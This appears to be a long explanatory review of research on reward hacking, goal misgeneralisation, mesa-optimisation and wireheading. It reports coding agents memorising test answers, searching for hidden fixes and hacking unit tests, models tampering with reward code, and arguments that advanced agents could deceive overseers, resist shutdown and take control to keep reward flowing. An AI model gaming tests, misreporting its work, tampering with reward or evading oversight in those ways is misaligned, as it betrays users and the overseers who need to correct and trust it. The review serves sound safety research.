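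*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. In the more severe cases, at the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised answers.

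Zhao and colleagues applied Skalse and colleagues' definition directly. They treated the visible tests as the proxy and the hidden tests as the true reward, and called the whole gap between the two scores reward hacking. The memorised table is reward hacking, but a program whose parts work separately and fail together may just be poorly engineered, and this method can't distinguish the two. The eighteenth-century test for the goodness of air had a similar problem, since it made an unfamiliar gas look like a familiar one. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill.

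Other researchers have studied what agents do as well as what they score. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight models three attempts at each of 20 difficult repair tasks from large software projects. Gui had first removed every copy of the answer and cut off network access. Nearly every model searched for the existing fix at some point, and at least one did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. The models usually began searching after an honest attempt had stalled, and more of them tended to search on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran separately as a baseline, did essentially no such searching.

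Gui interprets the behaviour as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answer was actually available. That explanation assumes only that training selects for reward. A reward-maximiser would behave similarly, because cheating becomes more attractive as the chance of honest success falls. Gui observed the models' behaviour but not their training, so the results fit both explanations. Neither explains by itself why Anthropic's model abstained, which would require knowing how Anthropic trained it.

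The 2016 list's main prediction has held up well. Amodei and colleagues wrote, when their examples were mostly games and imaginary robots, that reward hacking would probably become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Coding agents now do it in ordinary commercial work. The SpecBench results support the prediction about environments, since longer tasks had larger gaps. The prediction about agents has less support, because stronger models did better on SpecBench and *EvilGenie* found no trend. Amodei and colleagues also proposed trip wires, which are weaknesses that designers plant on purpose to see whether an agent exploits them. ImpossibleBench, which Gui describes, works on a similar principle. Its tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent that passes them has not followed those instructions.

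Even the vocabulary is still used, though now for software rather than robots. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) describes a scheme for classifying hacks in code, with categories that include reward tampering and wireheading. The 2016 list is less useful for failures that involve more than one system or task. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) concerns hacks that pass from one coding agent to another, which none of the five problems describes. Amodei and colleagues also did not suggest that a model that learns to cheat on tests might then misbehave in unrelated ways. Both omissions are weak evidence for the strong thesis, because nobody had coding agents like these to study in 2016.

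## Goal misgeneralisation: agents that learn a goal other than the reward

Researchers now use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent receives the right reward but learns a goal that fits that reward in training and diverges from it elsewhere. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something else. None of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 quite covers this failure. Distributional shift comes closest, but their main example of it was a speech recogniser that gets worse at its job. The reward-maximiser model does not predict goal misgeneralisation, because an agent whose goal is reward should keep seeking reward when its surroundings change, and should do badly only if it lacks skill.

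### An optimiser inside the network

Before the experiments, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished the purpose a system is trained for from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that, so the cap is not an optimiser. They thought that most networks that classify images are not optimisers either.

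Training might also produce a network that does search, and then there are two optimisers. The learning algorithm, which Hubinger and colleagues called the base optimiser, adjusts the network to do well on a base objective. In reinforcement learning this is usually the expected return, J(π). The network is a "mesa-optimiser", from a Greek word for "below", and has its own mesa-objective. This is whatever objective the learning algorithm happened to find that led to good performance in training, and nobody writes it down.

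The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. During training, an agent that looks for doors will score the same as one that looks for red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the first agent will go to the doors and the second will go to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues also compared training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children. They offered this comparison as an illustration and did not expect it to hold up under close examination.

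"Risks from Learned Optimization" divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between that objective and the mesa-objective. The boat race was a failure of outer alignment, because the score did not match the race. The agent that chases red objects is a failure of inner alignment, because its designer did want to reward reaching doors. The worst case the paper describes is deceptive alignment, in which a network with a different objective learns enough about the base objective to pursue it during training as a means to its own.

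The 2019 argument therefore made it an open question whether a trained system has reward as its goal, which is the central claim of the reward-maximiser model. Hubinger and colleagues also allowed that a trained network might have no objective at all.

### The coin at the end of the level

To test the idea, researchers needed a task in which two goals lead to the same behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. A popular benchmark, CoinRun, already met the first condition. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a simple platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. Only the coin brings reward. The program can generate new levels, so researchers can test agents on levels that weren't used in training. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every level,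 so an agent that had learned to run right would pass the test as easily as one that had learned to collect coins.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then moved the coin to random places in new levels. The agent still dodged the obstacles and reached the end, but generally ignored the coin.

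Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. Most of these successes were accidental. A policy that only moved or jumped to the right collected the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, because the coin often lay in its path. Armstrong and colleagues thought the trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points probably came from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent of this kind earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. In Langosco and colleagues' own comparison, however, the agent missed the coin less often than one that ignored it would have.

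When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably, and more variety improved this further. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

Misgeneralisation was harder to remove in a maze task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

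Variety in training only helps if somebody knows which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues pointed out that many features always stay fixed during training without anyone choosing to fix them. They imagined an assistant that learned to arrange its user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It learned the goal of booking restaurants, but she only wanted to meet her friends wherever she preferred.

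### A correct reward and a bad guide

Shah and colleagues also described an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in a set order. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles, kept losing reward, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random.

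This is stronger evidence against the reward-maximiser model than CoinRun, because the agent could observe the rewards it had just received. A reward-maximiser would have used them to discover its mistake, left the bot and tried another order. The reward was also correct, since the agent had only ever earned it for visiting the right sphere. However, the training included a separate exercise in predicting the bot's position. That may have drawn the agent's attention to the bot, although nothing rewarded the agent for following it.

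Shah and colleagues built many of their other examples to show goal misgeneralisation, and acknowledged that such examples give little information about how often it happens in practice.

### Whether the result broke the model or repaired it

On one reading, researchers still assumed a maximiser but located it inside the trained network. A mesa-optimiser still searches for ways to maximise an objective, and only the objective is different. Later definitions are similar. Langosco and colleagues said that an agent misgeneralises if it earns little of the intended reward, R, in changed surroundings because it is still competent but seems to be maximising some other reward, R′. In CoinRun, R is the reward for getting the coin and R′ would be a reward for reaching the right-hand end of the level. Arguments about reward-maximisers can then still apply with R′ in place of R, and Langosco and colleagues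 cited Turner's work on power-seeking as a reason to worry. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still lists goal misgeneralisation as one of two ways in which misaligned agency may arise "from reward maximization".

On the other reading, these results undermined the assumption that an agent's goal matches its reward. The reward-maximiser model was useful because anyone who knew the reward could work out what the agent would do. If an agent trained on R may pursue R′, and nobody knows R′ in advance, the model loses most of its predictive power. Shah and colleagues admitted that their own account cannot predict which goal a system will learn.

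One of Langosco and colleagues' less famous experiments supports this second reading. Their training method gives an agent two parts: an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. If the agent contained a maximiser, it would most naturally maximise the critic's estimate. That estimate was highest when the character was touching the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. A maximiser of the critic's estimate would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so "the agent maximises R′" is at best a loose summary of what it did.

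Goal misgeneralisation does not require a maximiser. Langosco and colleagues said explicitly that their work did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a system misgeneralises if it could achieve the intended goal in a new setting but its behaviour fits a different goal. They added that the system need not represent a goal or "desire" anything. They applied this definition to the language model Gopher in an experiment that involved no reward. They showed it ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknown quantities, and it learned to respond with questions about the values of the unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?"

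Other researchers had studied much the same failure without thinking about agents. Shah and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Machine-learning researchers call this a spurious correlation. Alignment researchers added a distinction between losing a skill and using it for the wrong goal, and a reason to fear the second more. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains the reason using an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the world makes the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. The argument that the failure could be catastrophic therefore relies on the idea of a maximising agent, although the failure itself can be understood without it.

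The history also fits Kuhn's account of anomalies poorly. People in the field had discussed such failures informally since at least 2016, and Hubinger and colleagues' example of the red doors closely resembles that of the coin. The researchers who ran the experiment expected its result. They were also insiders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation, supported the 2019 paper, and AI Safety Camp and Open Philanthropy helped to fund the CoinRun work. This counts against the strong thesis, because if the reward-maximiser model had insulated the community from other failures, the community would not have predicted this one and funded its demonstration.

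Once researchers had a definition and a test case, they treated goal misgeneralisation as a puzzle. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that maximising the average return is partly to blame, and proposes minimising the largest expected regret instead. Regret is how much less a policy earns in a level than the best possible policy would. If one training level in 1,000 has its coin in an unusual place, and an agent that runs right always misses it, the agent's average return barely falls, but its regret in that level is high.

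| Policy | Usual level | Unusual level | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Run right | 10 | 0 | 9.99 | 10 |

The averages hardly differ, so ordinary training barely favours one policy over the other, but the largest regrets differ greatly. The method does not yet prevent every case. Armstrong and colleagues instead used a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. It inferred two candidate rewards from unlabelled levels, a person chose between them, and the resulting agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. Both proposals change what the agent maximises, as did several of the remedies for the 2016 problems.

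### Turner's objection to the inner and outer split

Turner, whose theorems about power came from the older picture, thought the new vocabulary kept too much of that picture. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he criticised the plan of writing a reward that captures what people want and then training a system to care only about maximising it. He argued that reward is a tool for shaping a network and need not resemble the goal, just as a chisel need not resemble the statue. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, though she doesn't care about lifted paws for their own sake.

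If that is right, a mismatch between reward and goal is not in itself a failure. Turner held that human values such as loyalty to friends are mismatches with the brain's reward circuitry. He quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope, who wrote that by trying to prevent inner misalignment, researchers had managed to "almost completely wall off that entire search space of possible solutions". Pope's remark is testimony for something like the strong thesis, though he thought the field had shut out a kind of solution rather than a kind of failure.

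Hubinger had already conceded part of the point. In a remark that Turner quotes, he called it "our biggest mistake" that the terminology presupposes building an aligned model by finding an aligned loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and then training a model that optimises for it. In Collingwood's terms, he had found a presupposition of his own question, and it was relative rather than absolute, since he could state and criticise it.

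Chris van Merwijk, another of the 2019 authors, conceded less. Commenting on Turner's earlier essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he wrote that he and his colleagues had always understood that reward works by reinforcing computations already present in the network. Their argument about deception depended on this, because training can strengthen a deceptive network only if it reinforces whatever scores well, regardless of the motive. He considered calling reward an "objective" just a choice of words. He acknowledged that the paper might not have made the point clear, since some of its readers still believed in wireheading scenarios that he thought made no sense. Turner accepted that the authors had understood the mechanism, but mostly kept to his view. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thought that fewer people had made the mistake than Turner supposed.

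Van Merwijk's account of what the 2019 authors understood is the more convincing one. But the wording matters more than he allows, because it affects which outcomes count as problems. Under the original definitions, a system that learns an excellent goal from a crude reward is both outer and inner misaligned, even if it does exactly what its designers hoped.

### Option A

Language models can fail in much the same way as the CoinRun agent. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on school mathematics problems rewritten as multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training, the correct answer was always option A. The reward was always accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

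Mishra and colleagues then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B got 82 percent right after ordinary training. After the training in which A was always correct, it got only 31 percent right and chose A 94 percent of the time. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family were largely unaffected, but Llama 3.1-8B did worse than several smaller models. The researchers concluded that size alone does not determine which models are susceptible.

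Some models kept their mathematical ability, working out the correct number in their written reasoning and then selecting A anyway. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this happened in about 66 percent of answers according to a second language model acting as judge, but in 19 percent according to a stricter check that compared only the final numbers. The preference for A also spread to other subjects. A smaller Qwen2.5 model chose A on 72 to 80 percent of 50 general-knowledge questions, compared with 24 to 32 percent after ordinary training. When Mishra and colleagues offered it a choice between a harmful act and honest work, it picked the harmful act 84 percent of the time if that was option A, and never if it was option B. Further training with shuffled answers removed the preference in some models, but in two of three runs the smaller model still chose A on about 84 percent of the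 general-knowledge questions.

Mishra and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and it fits Shah and colleagues' definition, at least for the models that could still do the mathematics. But "choose A" is a strange thing to call a goal, because the model's behaviour isn't directed at any state of the world, and a habit that training reinforced explains the results just as well. The term is now used for behaviour that doesn't require the internal search or objective of the 2019 mesa-optimiser.

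In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) begin with the CoinRun agent and then suggest that the reward process itself is another proxy a model might learn to pursue. The reward-maximiser model assumes that every trained agent seeks reward, whereas Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as one of the wrong goals an agent may learn, and as something to test for in a given model.

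## Wireheading: do trained systems pursue the reward itself?

Wireheading depends on the reward-maximiser model more than any other failure on the 2016 list, since an agent has little reason to seize the source of its reward unless it wants reward. Theorists derived the failure from an idealised agent years before any real system could do it. Researchers have since begun to measure whether trained systems want reward, as the derivation assumes.

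### An ideal agent and its reward channel

The idealised agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised around 2000. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings that fits its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it, but theorists find it useful because it never fails through lack of skill, so its behaviour shows what maximising reward involves.

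In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter imagined an AIXI robot released into society. The robot starts with almost no knowledge of the world and needs a teacher. Its reward depends partly on the teacher and partly on its own condition, such as its battery charge. Hutter wrote that the robot might, among other things, manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward.

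Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, explained the motive with a chess-playing agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win. A sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can alter its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward. In their notation, a reward-maximiser values an action a at

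V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

Here B(s | a) is the probability the agent assigns to action a leading to state s, B(r | s) is the probability it assigns to then observing reward r, and the sum runs over all states and rewards. Everitt and Hutter compared this agent with one whose utility function u scores states of the world directly. The second agent values an action at Σ B(s | a) u(s), which does not include reward.

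Suppose the agent has a 60 percent chance of winning the game if it plays, and that altering the sensors takes so long that it loses.

| Action | Value to the reward-maximiser | Value to the agent that wants won games |
|---|---|---|
| Play | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Alter the sensors | 1 | −1 |

The reward-maximiser alters its sensors, while the other agent plays chess. But somebody has to write u for the other agent, which is hard when the goal is something like making people happy.

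Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had made a similar argument with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Bill Hibbard set out their reasoning in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward, less than 1, that it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least P, because a working box supplies a constant reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If r is 0.6, using the box is certain to be better once P is above about 0.71. Hibbard noted that these arguments were not complete proofs.

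Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion about agents that pursue a goal other than reward and agents that try to predict their observations. All of these agents judge their success by what they observe, and an agent with a delusion box can fake what it observes. Researchers could therefore have stated the problem without mentioning reward, but they usually stated it in terms of reward because they had reward-maximising agents in mind. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid with a tile that lets an agent that steps on it replace all its future rewards with a number of about 10^16. The accompanying text calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational choice for a reward-maximising agent.

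Everitt and Hutter treated wireheading as a puzzle and proposed a solution. Their agent uses reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. For any given state, it predicts both the reward its sensors will report and the reward the true utility function would give. These predictions agree in a normal state. Once the agent has altered its sensors to report 1, it is nearly certain that they will report 1, but much less confident that the true utility function would give 1, because altering a sensor does not win the game. The agent may only take actions that keep the two predictions in agreement. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent under this rule ranks actions by the states they lead to, so it has no incentive to tamper. Without the rule, it values actions exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does. They left open how to give an agent predictions that agree in the right cases.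 The reward-maximiser model had supplied both the problem and the standard for judging a solution, much as the corpuscular view did for collisions.

### Six assumptions about an advanced agent

An argument about AIXI applies to real systems only if something connects the two, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) tried to provide that connection in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They considered an agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. People send the agent a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, and it has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

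Michael Cohen restated the argument's assumptions in an essay for a prize competition, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The agent in question plans over the long term in an environment that it has to learn about. The six assumptions are roughly these:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
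3. It has no large bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical reward signal, compared with the hypothesis that its designers intended.
4. It can run a cheap experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough available actions can probably do it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible.

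An agent that is rewarded for winning simulated games of chess might suppose that the reward comes from winning, or from a memory cell in the computer that records whether it has won. Every game it has played fits both hypotheses. Assumptions 1 and 3 imply that it takes both seriously, and 2 and 4 imply that it tests them, perhaps by changing the memory cell during a game it has not won. When the reward arrives anyway, the agent's best plan is to control the memory cell and prevent anyone from interfering with it. Assumption 5 makes it likely that such a plan exists, and assumption 6 implies that people who tried to stop the agent would lose.

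Cohen acknowledged several exceptions. An agent that has only seen chess boards would probably favour the hypothesis that reward comes from winning, because a world consisting of one chess board is far simpler to describe than a world containing a computer that simulates one. An agent that cares only about the near future might decide the experiment is not worthwhile. Training that keeps an agent close to human behaviour might prevent it from exploring as assumption 2 requires. But he doubted that developers would avoid the assumptions by accident. Using deliberately optimistic estimates, he gave a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without such precautions would violate at least one assumption.

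The first of the six assumptions implies that the agent wants reward, though this is not explicit in any of them. An agent will look for the origin of its reward only if it has some use for the answer. Cohen recognised that the main objection to his argument came from people who thought that a trained agent "won't even be trying to maximize reward".

### Turner's objection

Turner had made that objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimisers. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A person like this would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without the pleasure.

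He reasoned from what reward does during training. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations that lead it to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The button played no part in the robot's decisions, so there are no computations about the button to strengthen. If the robot later learns what the button does, it will have no particular desire to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because if it wants rubbish put away and understands that pressing the button would make it care about pressing the button, it can foresee that less rubbish would be put away.

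A calculation shows how much this depends on the learning method. Suppose that a button worth 10 points is five steps away, that a task worth 1 point is available immediately, and that γ is 0.9. A planner that knows about the button values it at 0.9^5 × 10 = 5.9, so it ignores the task and walks to the button, even if it has never pressed one before. A policy-gradient learner works differently. It acts, observes the reward that follows, and makes the actions it took more or less likely. The simplest method of this kind changes the network's parameters, θ (theta), by

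Δθ = α G ∇ log π(a | s)

G is the discounted reward that followed action a in situation s, α (alpha) is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and the last term is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more likely. The formula includes only actions the agent has taken, so if it has never pressed the button, the 10 points have no effect on it.

Suppose the learner has two options, keeps a preference score for each, and at first chooses the task 99 percent of the time. With α at 0.1, a single update changes its behaviour as follows.

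| Option | Discounted reward | Chance at first | Chance after doing the task once | Chance after pressing the button once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | 99% | 99.002% | 96.9% |
| Walk to the button | 5.9 | 1% | 0.998% | 3.1% |

Doing the task makes the learner slightly less likely to press the button, but pressing it once triples that chance, and further presses would soon make it the usual choice. What the learner ends up doing therefore depends on whether it happens to try the button. Turner advised keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can foresee the effects of pressing it.

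Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but Turner argued that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where a robot that tried every possible action once would soon destroy itself. A person whose learning was certain to find the best policy would cross the world to take cocaine if it were rewarding enough, but most people never try it.

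He agreed that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead, but he did not think real training produces anything like AIXI. He expected intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, as many people do, but not as their main motive. In September 2023 he qualified his claim further, adding a note that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world to plan with.

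### Who believed that reward was the goal

Turner thought the mistake was common among experts and that teaching helped to spread it. A standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner wrote that he had done a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and had still believed that trained agents try to maximise reward. If students learn mainly from exercises, as Kuhn thought, the exercises may have contributed too. In the small problems that students usually start with, the algorithm does find the best policy, so they rarely need to distinguish an agent that pursues reward itself from one that has learned behaviour that produces it.

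Turner's reading of other people is less reliable. In December 2025 he wrote that prominent thinkers had seemed to assume that reinforcement learning leads to reward optimisation by definition. His example was *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky does warn there that even an agent that had learned perfectly to want a high reward signal would be deadly, because it could get one by deceiving or replacing the people who send it. But this warning only applies if training produces such an agent. Elsewhere he denies that training on an exact objective creates an AI that goes on pursuing that objective in new circumstances, and he supports the denial with the same comparison to evolution that Turner uses. He complains that nobody knows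 how to make training instil any particular goal. He therefore agreed with Turner that reward need not become the goal, but drew a much gloomier conclusion.

Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, is a better example. Turner described a workshop talk in which Bengio said that trained policies would maximise reward by default and cited the paper by Cohen and his colleagues. One reader of Turner's account thought Bengio might have meant only that training searches for the policy with the most reward. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio meant the trained policies themselves.

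*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio led, supports Turner's account of him. It concedes that a simple agent may merely associate reward with doing what people want, but argues that a smarter one would see that tampering with its reward could bring it the maximum at every step, forever. To keep that reward coming, the agent would need electricity, spare parts and protection from people who want to stop it. It would therefore have reasons to preserve itself, deceive people and perhaps take control of much of the economy.

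This argument is hard to test. According to *Superintelligent Agents*, an agent that expects vast rewards after a takeover may not pursue reward beforehand except to avoid suspicion. The theory is therefore compatible with an agent that never tampers with its reward and with one that tampers whenever it can. Kuhn's astronomers could compare the moon's observed motion with its predicted motion, but a lack of tampering in today's systems counts against this theory only if someone specifies when the tampering should begin.

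### Planning, new games and prior knowledge

Turner's argument works best for agents that learn only from actions they have taken, and many agents learn in other ways. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes describes a model-based agent as one that learns to predict its surroundings and its own future rewards. Like the planner in the example, it can imagine pressing a button it has never pressed, predict a large reward, and press it. But its prediction depends on what it thinks produced its past rewards. If it has learned that reward comes from putting rubbish in a bin, it may predict no reward from the button. Whether a model-based agent wireheads therefore depends largely on Cohen's third assumption. Turner had considered some model-based designs and thought his main lessons still applied, though he expected the design to affect which values an agent acquires.

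In his essay, Cohen replied to Turner by imagining an agent dropped into a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, the agent must use some early attempts to discover what produces reward, and then produce more of it. Cohen concluded that an agent with this ability can deliberately optimise reward, and that it would find the same strategy effective elsewhere. He granted that an agent could play superhuman chess simply by trying to win. Turner had also cited the fact that most people do not devote themselves to stimulating the brain's reward system, but Cohen argued that this is because many human desires are innate. Teenagers, for example, can be attracted to other people before anyone has touched them romantically.

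The argument about video games is persuasive about ability, since a system that can handle any new game must be able to look for whatever raises the score. It is less persuasive about motive. A person who works out how to score in an unfamiliar game doesn't usually then tamper with the scoreboard, and a system might look for the score only in situations that resemble games. Cohen's point about instincts makes humans weaker evidence for Turner's view, but it isn't evidence that trained systems will seek reward.

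Language models posed a bigger problem for Turner's position, and he eventually accepted part of the criticism. In 2022 he had reasoned that training could make reward a system's main goal only if the system began to think about reward before it had acquired other goals. He assumed that it would know nothing about reward at that stage. But a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning, reward and misbehaving AI before its own reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about what will earn reward, and this helps it succeed, training will strengthen that reasoning. In terms of the earlier table, the model starts with a real chance of walking towards the button. Turner had said in the original essay that he had not yet analysed this case.

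### Eight edits in 33,000 trials

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether a model would tamper with its reward. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. By Turner's count, it modified the reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

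The result supports Turner, because the researchers had tried to lead the model towards tampering and it almost never tampered. It also counts against the simplest version of the reward-maximiser model, in which any agent that can raise its own reward does so. But the test covers only tampering. A system could choose all its ordinary actions to get reward and still leave the reward code alone, perhaps because it never considered changing it. Turner acknowledged this gap, and said that nobody yet had a reliable way to find out why an AI took a given action. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be talking loosely about doing well, imitating stories about AI, or seeking reward as a step towards some other goal.

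Turner made these remarks in December 2025, when people were asking him whether widespread reward hacking had proved him wrong. He said it had not, because a model that writes the expected test results into its program has found an unintended solution, which is specification gaming, and need not be pursuing reward at all. Olli Järviniemi, who had reviewed the 2022 essay favourably, described the same kind of behaviour differently. He counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests as a real example of reward-seeking, but stressed that it was compatible with Turner's main point. The shared vocabulary makes such disagreements hard to settle. In March 2026 *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguished two things the term covers: training that reinforces bad behaviour because it scores well, and a model's cheating on a task described in its instructions. Either can happen without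 the other, and neither is the same as a model wanting reward.

Turner still held that reward is not by definition the goal of a trained system, that realistic reward functions do not represent goals, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily try to optimise the reward signal, though he had become less confident of the last claim. Besides the point about prior knowledge, he thought it would be easy to train a language model to prioritise reward on purpose. He also thought models might learn from their training data that clever AIs always seek reward and then behave accordingly, an idea related to the persona account of emergent misalignment.

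He also stated what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a system that, given a clear choice, preferred getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward, more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that encouraged it, and the system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Committing to such a test in advance allows a result to count as an anomaly. The requirement to try to influence the reward signal makes the test stricter than his 2022 definition, under which a reward optimiser only had to prefer reward to the task, whether or not it tampered with anything.

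### Measuring the grader gap

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), published seven months later, addressed the difficulty of finding out why a system acts as it does. It was a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers changed what a model believed about which outputs its grader (the automated process that scores them) rewards, and measured how far its behaviour followed. They used this method instead of trying to infer the model's motives from its explanations.

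The researchers used synthetic document finetuning, which meant training models further on thousands of invented news articles, internal memos, academic papers and other documents that presented certain claims about the grader as fact. Just telling a model what the grader wants would not work well, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so a model could not copy the behaviour from them.

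The main experiments used harmless features of computer code, for example whether a program builds a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an ordinary loop. If a model learned that the grader rewarded comprehensions and began to write more of them, it might be seeking reward, but it might also have inferred that users wanted comprehensions. Early experiments ran into exactly this ambiguity. Højmark and colleagues resolved it by making two copies of each model and giving each copy two opposed beliefs. One copy learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then calculated

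Grader gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where each rate is the share of programs that use comprehensions. Suppose that the first copy uses them in 90 percent of its programs and the second in 20 percent. The grader gap is 70 percentage points, which means that the model mostly sides with the grader. A model that always followed its users would have a gap of −100, and one that ignored both would score about 0.

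The researchers used log-odds for many comparisons because percentages compress differences near 0 and 100. The log-odds of a rate p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Rises from 50 to 59 percent and from 90 to 99 percent are both 9 points, but the first adds about 0.36 to the log-odds and the second about 2.4.

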